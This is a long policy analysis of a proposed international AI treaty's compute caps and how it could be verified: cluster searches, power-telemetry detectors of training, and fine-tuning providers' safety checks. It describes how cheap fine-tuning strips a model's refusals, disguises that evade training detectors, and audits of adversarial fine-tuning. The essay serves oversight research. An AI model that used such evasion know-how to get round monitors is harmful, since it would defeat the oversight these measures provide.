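The $15 fine-tuning run took 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, about 24,000 times less than the post-training cap. Sixteen H100s at full speed would finish it in under five minutes. The s1 reasoning run and the hostile fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* were also thousands of times below the cap. Even restoring filtered knowledge to a model that uses a trillion weights per token would take only 6 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming a guess of one billion training tokens, which is below the reporting threshold.

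Scher and colleagues proposed the cap because of models that already exist. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had released the weights of many. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models, but feasible to stop large modifications. Without a separate cap, a developer could take a model that already exceeds the limit for new ones and add almost another 10^24 FLOP of training.

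For the 70-billion-weight model in the example, the cap allows about 240 billion tokens of further training, or 1.6 per cent of the computation used to pretrain it. The EU's one-third threshold for the same model is 21 times higher. A developer that exceeds the EU threshold has to do paperwork, whereas one that exceeded MIRI's cap would be breaking an international ban.

Some post-training is large enough to be illegal under the draft. The $294,000 that DeepSeek spent on R1 would buy 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of full speed, that is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or twice the cap, though reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently. At the same price, the attacker with $1 million that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could buy about seven times the cap, or nearly three times at the $5 an hour assumed earlier. By the same method, VibeThinker's 3,900 chip-hours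 is about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so its developers would not have had to tell anyone, even though the model roughly matched a far larger one at competition mathematics.

The cap would therefore restrain well-funded organisations that use known methods on a large scale. Scher and colleagues warn that an innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning could undermine the cap and endanger the whole agreement with little notice, which is one reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

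Successive small runs could also weaken the cap. The draft's articles on definitions and training apply the limits to each run and don't specify whether several runs on one model count together. A developer might therefore not need approval for a series of modifications, each below 10^22 FLOP, however much compute they used in total.

The treaty would also have to start early enough. Scher and colleagues say that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control its use as well as further training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which widely available models are generally capable but cannot yet do some dangerous task, so the risk might come from fine-tuning them. If a small fine-tuning run were enough, a cap of 10^23 would be far too high, and a cap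 low enough to prevent such a run would apply to almost anyone with a good computer.

### How to find a hidden cluster

Most owners of large clusters would presumably declare them. Scher and colleagues propose searching for the undeclared clusters in order of size, starting with the largest. Authorities would locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Locating the rest, down to 16 H100-equivalents, would take until the second year.

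This timetable roughly matches how long a cluster of each size needs to reach 10^24 FLOP. Reaching the post-training cap takes a tenth as long. A cluster of 100 H100s could reach the cap in 12 days, so it could exceed the cap eight times before the authorities were due to find it.

A search would probably begin with sales records, because a few companies make nearly all AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them, and Epoch AI had identified facilities holding only 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

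Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill 10,000 sites of 100 chips each. Smuggling makes the records less reliable. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Investigators could also use satellite photos to look for buildings that house large clusters. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a large cluster needs cooling equipment that is visible from above. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for three cluster sizes, with the last column calculated for chips running at full speed.

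| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Time to reach the post-training cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 28 hours |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings | 12 days |

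The chips in a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square metres, so the cluster's cooling towers look too big for the building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings. An array of towers beside a small building is therefore a good reason to send an inspector.

Joshua Clymer tested this approach with software that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the false-positive rate, which would determine how many buildings inspectors had to visit needlessly. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure is based on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

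A cluster of 1,000 chips uses cooling equipment that would look normal on a hospital roof. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside of a building, and a government can keep them out of its airspace.

Electricity records offer some independent evidence, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Investigators would have a manageable list to check if they looked only at sites drawing more than 10 megawatts. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are above that size, though cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw steady power on that scale.

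There are somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres at the one-megawatt scale, and cold stores and telephone exchanges use electricity in similar patterns. A 0.1-megawatt cluster would be one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States alone. Utility records would miss a site that generated its own power.

Scher and Thiergart had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. They calculated that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and judged that a state could probably hide a site of that size.

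That leaves informants, such as the technicians who install the chips and the suppliers who sell the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten expect informants to become less useful as sites shrink, because smaller sites have fewer workers. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors even for clusters of 16, since governments would sign such a treaty only if many people already feared AI. This is plausible for a secret state project with hundreds of staff, but a private cluster of 16 might need only one person, who would be unlikely to report their own violation.

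Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. Even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 might escape detection if they were deliberately concealed. The treaty's registration threshold is more than 600 times lower than the size at which searches for buildings start to work well.

Scher and Thiergart argue that it is better to track each chip from the factory than to search for data centres. Fewer than 20 plants can make advanced AI chips. Over 80 per cent of data centre power goes to other kinds of computing, so tracking chips would let inspectors avoid many irrelevant and sensitive buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if tracking new chips worked, authorities would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began. Inspectors would still have to work out what the registered chips were doing.

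### Why researchers leave out gaming cards

Tracking chips from the factory works best for specialised hardware that few people buy. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They point out that 100 high-end gaming cards can do as much arithmetic as 33 H100 AI chips. To verify how a few dozen AI chips are used, a government would therefore also have to make sure that nobody was secretly assembling 100 gaming cards from ordinary shops.

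They also have a technical reason, which is that many verification methods rely on samples and approximate measurements, so a small violation can fall within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues suggest that leaving out small-scale computing may even be an advantage, because it limits how far governments can intrude. But they admit that a very capable model might be dangerous without running on thousands of chips.

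Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude consumer cards, and leave open whether people could use them to break an agreement. Scher and Thiergart think pooled gaming cards would be a major problem for verification if they became useful for large training runs, and that dealing with this problem could seriously harm privacy. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice any large attempt.

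MIRI's draft treats consumer hardware less consistently. Its registration threshold depends on total speed and covers any chips that can be used for AI, so by Baker and colleagues' ratio it would apply to about 50 gaming cards in one room. But governments would only have to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and a single card is about a third of that. Someone could buy 50 cards one at a time without any sale reaching the monitoring threshold.

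Cheap fine-tuning takes far fewer than 50 cards. One card running at a third of an H100's speed could perform all the operations in the $15 run in about nine hours, though holding the 70-billion-weight model at 4-bit precision would take two such cards.

### Training across many small sites

The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, even when they are in different places. A large training run spread over many small sites would therefore be illegal, but inspectors might see only what look like separate clusters, each too small to register.

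*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a simulation study from MIRI, concludes that a determined developer could exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under two years with about $1.6 million of unregistered hardware. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost $31 million, and 10^26 would cost $3.8 billion.

These estimates extrapolate from much smaller experiments. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so costs at the upper end are very uncertain. The conclusion about 10^24 FLOP requires little extrapolation, since the published run used almost half that much compute. Rahman assumes that the developer has enough good training data and is willing to risk discovery for up to two years.

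Rahman recommends that owners also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory built into AI chips (the amount in 16 H100s), even if its total speed is below the existing threshold. This is because memory limits the size of the model that a site can train. In the simulation, the added test raised the cost of an illegal 10^25 FLOP model by roughly half, and the developer needed about five times as many sites to get a model of the same quality.

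The extra burden on other people would be small. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, and film studios' rendering machines generally use a different kind. The next table gives Rahman's ratings of this and other measures.

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
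| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends using the last four together. The memory threshold would make whistleblower programmes more effective, because an operation spread over more sites needs more staff, any of whom might report it. American financial regulators pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and Rahman proposes a similar scheme for illegal training. Location checks would take longer to introduce because many existing chips lack the necessary features.

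The memory threshold would do little to help enforce the post-training cap. Sixteen H100s have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so their owner would still not have to register them. Running at full speed at a single site, they could reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. They also have enough memory to fully fine-tune the 70-billion-weight model in the example.

### Is it worth the intrusion?

The draft would give governments considerable power even if they never inspected home computers. They would inspect private data centres, approve sales of AI chips, and monitor researchers for work on banned topics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They propose to reduce the risk by sharing control among several states, defining the powers narrowly and making their use transparent.

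Their main reply is that the alternative would be worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. That is a strong argument for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but anyone who thinks it is distant or unlikely has much less reason to accept the surveillance.

One commenter on the LessWrong post thinks superintelligence might take only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. The commenter argues that policing runs that small would be so impractical that governments need a plan that does not depend on it. Another commenter, who would like the proposal to succeed, warns that politicians may dismiss a 10^24 FLOP limit because it is far below the thresholds in European and Californian law.

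Scher and colleagues want to prevent large advances, not police every run. They think that whatever someone can train on 16 H100s in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk. They also doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. This answers much of the privacy objection, and it means they deliberately left out protection against cheap fine-tuning.

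The draft can tolerate small runs only if training methods are kept from improving. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, in two and a half years a single H100 could do what takes 16 today. Governments would then have to register individual chips, and eventually gaming cards, to maintain the same protection. To avoid this, the draft restricts the work of people with the skills to improve the methods, a group Scher and colleagues estimate at thousands or tens of thousands. Those restrictions would not prevent people from removing a model's refusals, because that takes no new research.

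## Recognising training from a chip's power and telemetry

An authority that knows where a chip is still has to work out what the chip is computing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early scheme for checking large training runs on known chips. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained with about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP.)

### Snapshots and inspections

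Under Shavit's scheme, built-in software on each data-centre AI chip would copy the weights in the chip's memory at random times, about once every ten days, and save each copy. It would also record a hash of each copy, a short code that no other set of weights would produce. The chip's owner would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and the weights at intermediate stages.

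Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask the owner for the matching transcripts. They would then repeat short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust, to check that the transcript leads to the saved weights. A genuine transcript would show how much computation the run used and what data went into it. In 2023 nobody had a dependable test for forged transcripts, and Shavit left that as an open problem.

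The number of inspections depends on the size of the run. Suppose that an owner has 1,000 H100s and uses ten of them for a year to train a model as large as GPT-3. A randomly chosen chip has a 1 per cent chance of being one of the ten, and each of those has a 95 per cent chance of having saved a snapshot in the past 30 days. Each inspection therefore has about a 0.95 per cent chance of finding evidence. For a 90 per cent chance of finding some, inspectors need s inspections, where:

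1 − (1 − 0.0095)^s = 0.9, so s ≈ 240

The table gives Shavit's figures for runs and owners of different sizes.

| Size of the run (FLOP) | H100-days of work | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 29,600 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 115,000 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
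| 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.5 million | Run too large | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit also calculated that 232 inspectors, making about 232,000 inspections a year, could catch training runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not secretly building nuclear weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

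The scheme is much worse at detecting small runs. The $15 fine-tuning run takes one chip about three hours. At one snapshot every ten days, the chip has a 1.2 per cent chance of saving a snapshot during the run, so inspectors who read the records of every chip in the world would miss about 99 in 100 such runs. More frequent snapshots would help, but each one briefly stops the chip and any others working with it. Shavit acknowledges that the scheme does not cover small-scale training or the fine-tuning of existing models.

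One of its precautions would also hinder legitimate fine-tuning. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random weights, to stop owners from reporting one long run as several short ones. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so it would need an exception or a transcript from the original developer.

Shavit also knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing unrelated work such as climate modelling. Until someone found one, some chips would have to go unmonitored. Several research teams worked on this problem in 2026 using the physical traces of training.

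### Why training leaves a trace

Training includes a backward pass, in which the chip carries the error signal back through the model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training therefore takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model on the same number of tokens. No disguise can avoid this extra energy use altogether, because the model can't learn without the backward pass.

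Energy use alone does not identify training, since an inspector doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed. Running a model can also look much like training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 ways of running a model on an H100, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training. Detectors therefore also have to measure how the readings change over time.

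A chip's power draw dips briefly each time the optimiser updates the weights, because this step mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and involves little arithmetic. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this dip distinguishes training better than anything else in a training step.

The rhythm becomes much stronger when thousands of chips train one model together, because they all alternate in step between computing and exchanging gradients. Computing usually fills 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, according to Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). *EasyRider* (2026) reports that a large cluster can shed 80 to 95 per cent of its load within a fraction of a second, and do so again every few seconds.

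Swings of this size can reach the public electricity grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year-long record from the American utility Dominion with a cycle that repeated about every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook the cycle for a grid stability problem. Nobody needed a special sensor to notice training on that scale, but a single chip does not produce swings this large.

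### Readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They took these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200, a data-centre chip newer than the H100. The chips trained a model in 867 runs and ran one in 352. In the other 185, they did unrelated work, such as simulating physics, mining cryptocurrency or rendering video, or sat idle.

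The detector was a random forest, a program that combines the answers of hundreds of simple decision trees. Given 30 seconds of readings, it was 98.2 per cent accurate in identifying whether a chip was training. It detected 98.9 per cent of training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else (its false-positive rate). Five seconds of readings gave nearly the same accuracy. The detector was also more than 99 per cent accurate on undisguised work running on a chip model left out of its training data.

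The team disguised 421 of the training runs. Over five rounds, they looked for disguises that fooled the detector, then retrained it on them. It caught an average of 92.2 per cent of training under a disguise it had not seen before, and at least 99.6 per cent when the job used several chips. Jobs on a single chip were easier to hide, and cheap fine-tuning often needs only one.

### A probe on the power cable

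An owner who controls a chip's software can falsify the chip's telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The probe took ten million readings a second.

All the training they recorded was fine-tuning, so their experiment is closer to the problem of cheap fine-tuning. They used 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion weights and recorded each one ten times while it ran normally and ten times during each of three kinds of fine-tuning, one of them low-rank. They also recorded 25 kinds of non-AI work ten times each, for a total of 930 ordinary five-second recordings.

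Their detector sorted the recordings into training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even though none of the models in the test recordings had been used to train it. It still reached about 95 per cent with only 38,000 readings a second, so a much slower instrument might be enough. They then made another 680 recordings, this time of disguised training. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

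A slowdown of 69 per cent would be ruinous for a company spending $100 million on a frontier model, but it would raise the cost of the $15 run to only about $49. Rahman and Tajdari argue that hiding is uneconomic at frontier scale, which seems right, but their argument is much weaker for small jobs.

Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment is also a limited test of what would happen in a working data centre. They used a single chip, and the models in their "running" recordings read text but never generated any. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, later tried their two published detectors on new recordings from an H200. One mistook every recording of a model reading prompts for training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 per cent of the time, but it completely missed one hidden training run. Kimpson's different equipment and model may account for some of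 the errors, but an authority's would probably be different too.

### The hardest case

Disguised low-rank fine-tuning was the hardest case to detect in both studies. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught it 42.6 per cent of the time before it was trained on examples of this disguise and 100 per cent afterwards. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught it 30 to 74 per cent of the time at first, 48 to 88 per cent after it was trained on other disguises, and at least 98 per cent once they added a rule for detecting the optimiser's dip.

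Low-rank fine-tuning changes very few numbers, so the dip in power while the optimiser updates them is much shorter. The chip also skips the gradients of the frozen weights, so training takes only about twice the arithmetic of running the model, instead of three times as in full fine-tuning.

The improved detection rates are encouraging, but they are for disguises the researchers already knew about. Rahman and Tajdari's 100 per cent comes from a detector trained on the same type of disguise. Against a new type, performance would be closer to that of the 42.6 per cent detector. Gargiulo and Kulp chose the threshold for their extra rule so that it caused no additional false alarms in their own ordinary recordings, but it could cause some in other recordings.

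### A meter on the whole building

Fitting one meter to a building's power supply would be much easier than fitting a probe to every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether such a meter could detect training. They used simulated data because data-centre owners rarely release real power records. They based the simulated training on Ko and Zhu's model and wrote their own model of inference (running finished AI models for users).

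They simulated two kinds of data centre, one where a single large training run used 90 per cent of the computing power and one where inference used that share instead. In both, four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs used the rest. The detector used a method developed for sonar to look for a strong, slowly drifting rhythm in five minutes of power readings. With at least two readings a second, it caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised large runs at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

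This detector is designed to find one dominant run. In both cases, the fine-tuning jobs are part of the background, and the team set the alarm threshold high enough to ignore them. Each job uses 1.25 per cent of the computing power, which would be about 125 chips in a centre with 10,000, whereas the $15 run uses one chip. When the team measured a single A100, an older data-centre chip, the rhythm of training changed its power draw by only a few watts, which is less than one part in a million of the power used by a 10-megawatt building.

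For large runs, the meter looks useful even against an owner who tries to hide training. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise, and the most effective hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, however, the detector caught 87 per cent of runs that used this disguise. In small experiments, the disguise also nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result.

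Real data centres may be harder to monitor than simulated ones. Operators have engineering reasons to smooth out power swings, as *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes, and smoothing weakens the signal at the meter. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing meters closer to the chips in such cases.

### Checking declared work

All three detectors try to recognise training. In Kimpson's November study, the owner instead declares what a chip will do, inspectors record the current it draws while doing that work, and an alarm goes off if the current later looks different. This detector needs no examples of forbidden work, so in principle it can catch disguises that nobody has thought of.

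Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current readings from one H200. On the day set aside for testing, the detector caught all 188 complete episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds of the first training step. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That is fast enough to catch a run that removes a model's refusals in a few minutes. But the test was quite easy in other ways. It used only one model, which had 168 million weights, the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours, and Kimpson did not test disguised low-rank fine-tuning. A commercial service running dozens of models for thousands of customers would have far more work to declare, and inspectors would need recordings of all of it.

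The recordings must also be complete and genuine. If they include training, the detector can treat later training as normal without any sign that something is wrong. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly run known training on the chip to check that the alarm still works.

### How many alarms would be false

When Rahman and Tajdari's detector reported training, it was right 97.4 per cent of the time, partly because training made up 62 per cent of their runs. An authority looking for forbidden training would probably find it much rarer.

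Suppose that it monitors 100,000 chips, of which 1 per cent are training without permission and the rest are not training at all. If the detector checks each chip once, with the same recall and false-positive rate as in the experiment, it produces:

- 1,000 × 0.989 = 989 true alarms
- 99,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,029 false alarms

Only about a quarter of the alarms are true. The proportion falls quickly as forbidden training gets rarer.

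| Chips training without permission | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1 per cent) | 989 | 3,029 | 25 per cent |
| 100 (0.1 per cent) | 99 | 3,057 | 3 per cent |
| 10 (0.01 per cent) | 10 | 3,060 | 0.3 per cent |

The detector also flags permitted training, which makes the problem worse. If another 10,000 of the chips in the first row were training with permission, they would set off 9,890 more alarms. Only about 7 per cent of all alarms would then come from forbidden training. The authority could quickly dismiss many of the others if it had an up-to-date list of permitted jobs and the chips they were using.

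A real monitor would also check each chip thousands of times a day. Kimpson's detector reduces the resulting errors by raising an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive readings look wrong. Even so, at a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is based on a single false alarm, so it isn't a reliable estimate, but the true rate would have to be thousands of times lower for inspectors to visit every chip that raised an alarm.

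An authority could set the threshold higher and accept missing more training. If that cut the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent, the 99,000 chips not running training would produce 99 false alarms per check. Rahman and Tajdari do not report their detector's recall at that setting.

### What an alarm leaves open

Even an alarm that correctly detects training does not show whether the training is forbidden. Shavit observed that training a model to benefit society and training one for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Power and temperature readings do not include the code or the data.

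Rahman and Tajdari regard this as an advantage because an authority can monitor chips without seeing anyone's data or weights. That makes monitoring easier to accept, but the authority has to learn the purpose of the training in some other way.

Detectors can raise an alarm when no model is being trained. Kimpson and colleagues tested more elaborate versions of their building-level detector on five simulated loads that trained no model, such as a regular stream of user requests. Every version classed all five as training at least 97 per cent of the time. An alarm from Kimpson's later detector means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an honest mistake or a harmless change of plan.

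A power meter also gives a poor count of operations, which an authority would need to enforce a compute threshold. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work an A100 could do without its energy use looking suspicious. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's maximum output at its declared precision. (The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work might use faster, less precise arithmetic.) In an actual test, the team hid 41 per cent.

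With several extra powers for inspectors and some favourable assumptions about the hidden work, the upper limit on the share of capacity it could use fell to 5.9 per cent. That limit would be useful for a large cluster, because a frontier training run using only 5.9 per cent of the capacity would take a very long time. But 5.9 per cent of one A100 could do as much computation as the $15 run in under three days.

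An alarm is therefore most useful as a reason for inspectors to request more evidence, such as the training data, the finished model or a transcript of the kind Shavit describes. They would have to act quickly or make sure the evidence survived, since a run that removes a model's refusals can end within minutes. A detector could perhaps trigger one of Shavit's snapshots as soon as it recognised training, which would avoid the 1.2 per cent problem, but none of these experiments tested this combination.

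### Hardware, access and law

How much an authority can trust a chip's own readings depends on who controls the machine. A cloud company can collect readings from chips it rents out, because its customers do not normally control the system that takes them. Someone who runs their own chips could report false readings or replay old ones.

To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari say that the chip needs a protected way to read its own sensors, a built-in key to sign each reading, and a check at start-up that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues say that tamper-resistant ways to take the readings, and monitoring software that can prove it is genuine, do not yet exist.

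In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for signals that remain informative when an inspector can trust neither the chip nor the computer it is in. The method infers activity from the chip's timing and memory use. Such tests still have to run on the owner's hardware, which Kimpson and colleagues count as a weakness of this approach.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates workload classification as ready to use where owners cooperate, but not yet where they may cheat. Tamper-proof counters that record a chip's operations are much further off. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware of this kind, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. Even then, many older chips without it would still be in use.

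External probes don't require new chips, but inspectors need physical access to the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously and protect the probes from tampering. This is manageable for a few large data centres but would be a huge burden if it covered every office with a server.

No existing law comes close to requiring any of this. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures for training computation and had no independent technical way to check them. A law based on these detectors would have to make owners accept the sensors and let inspectors in. It would also have to specify what an owner must hand over after an alarm, and what happens if they refuse. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as auditors do in finance.

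Kimpson suggests going further and requiring owners to declare all the work their chips do. Any undeclared work would then break the rules, so inspectors would not have to prove that it was dangerous training. This makes sense for a treaty between rival states that covers a limited number of large sites. As a general law, it would require a university to tell the government before a student tried a new program.

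To catch all cheap fine-tuning, the law would also have to cover chips in people's homes. Shavit considers surveillance of personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds" and limits the scheme to specialised data-centre chips. This excludes gaming cards that are powerful enough for cheap fine-tuning.

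## Fine-tuning on a provider's servers

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service knows when training happens because it does the training itself. The customer uploads a file of examples, the company trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer uses the new model over the internet while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company therefore has the training data, the finished model and the customer's account, which together can show what the training was for and who ordered it.

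### OpenAI's service from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo from August 2023. Within two months, *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that ten training examples were enough to undo the model's safeguards, after which it responded to nearly any harmful instruction. The job cost less than $0.20, which would rent an H100 for under two and a half minutes at $5 an hour. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing.

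Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on popular, harmless datasets, which weakened its safeguards too, though less. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) warned in a policy brief on the study that customers could make a model less safe without meaning to. So a provider that finds a weakened model can't assume that the customer weakened it on purpose.

By 2025, the service gave different results. That June, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned three models on harmless questions and answers, then given them several hundred unsafe requests. Two small open-weight models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, complied with substantially more of the requests after fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer on average than before, although the results varied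 a good deal between nearly identical runs. Each GPT-4o-mini run cost $17.42 or $37.95, depending on the dataset.

In one logged job, training took 42 minutes, and OpenAI then spent 13 minutes evaluating the model against its usage policies before letting the customer use it. A test that only passes or blocks a model cannot make it safer than the original, so OpenAI was probably doing something else. Fraser and colleagues suspected extra safety measures during training or when the model answered, but they could not tell which. However, when the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini did comply with a request for hate speech, its answers were sometimes more abusive than the original's.

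The experiment suggests that OpenAI had become much better at stopping customers from weakening a model by accident. It provides little evidence about how well the service handled deliberate attempts, because the training data was harmless.

### Four points at which a provider can check

A provider can start by screening the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an older guide to fine-tuning OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, describes software that checks the uploaded file for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. If it finds anything above a set level of severity, the job fails before training starts. The customer pays nothing and gets a message naming the categories detected.

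The provider can test the finished model before releasing it to the customer. Microsoft's software holds a simulated conversation with the model and blocks the model if too many of its answers are harmful. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harm, each with its own pass mark, and a model that fails any of them stays blocked. Neither company's list has a separate category for hacking or biological weapons. OpenAI's category for "illicit" acts, which gives shoplifting as its example, presumably covers both.

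Both kinds of check seem to flag innocent customers, although neither guide gives a false-positive rate. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe, even though they had already fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on it and OpenAI's moderation tool had found nothing wrong with it. Another post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, describes a model that failed the safety test even though the same data and settings had passed before. A reply says OpenAI had issued a fix. These two unverified complaints illustrate how errors can happen, but they can't establish how common the errors are.

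Once the customer starts using the model, the provider can monitor the requests and answers. Partway through Fraser and colleagues' tests, OpenAI emailed to say it had flagged their account for generating political campaign material. Ten questions in the set of unsafe requests almost certainly caused the warning, and the team dropped them because they could not resolve the matter before their deadline. The warning may have been correct under OpenAI's rules, but it went to government scientists testing safety. The same set included requests for help with terrorism and financial crime, and the team mentions no warning about those, perhaps because the model mostly refused them.

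Finally, the provider can withdraw the model or close the account, even months after the training. Closing an account stops a person only if the provider knows who they are and can recognise them when they apply again.

Skilled attackers can defeat checks like these. The best recent measurements of how often they succeed come from a more thorough kind of check.

### How well automated audits work

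Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, had an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 do all the checking. The agent could read the training data, get a summary of the entire file, and question both the original model and the fine-tuned one. It could also write programs and run a test of 330 harmful requests, either in standard form or adapted to what it found in the data. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

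The researchers tried this on 13 models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight were made using attacks from published research, all of which had got past ordinary data screening. The other five were harmless, including one trained on Kashmiri text and one on protein data. The researchers audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set.

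The table shows the percentage of harmful audits in which the agent raised an alarm. Each column is for a different false-positive rate, which the researchers set by choosing the minimum score that counted as an alarm.

| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Training data only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
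| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| The same, plus the adapted test | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
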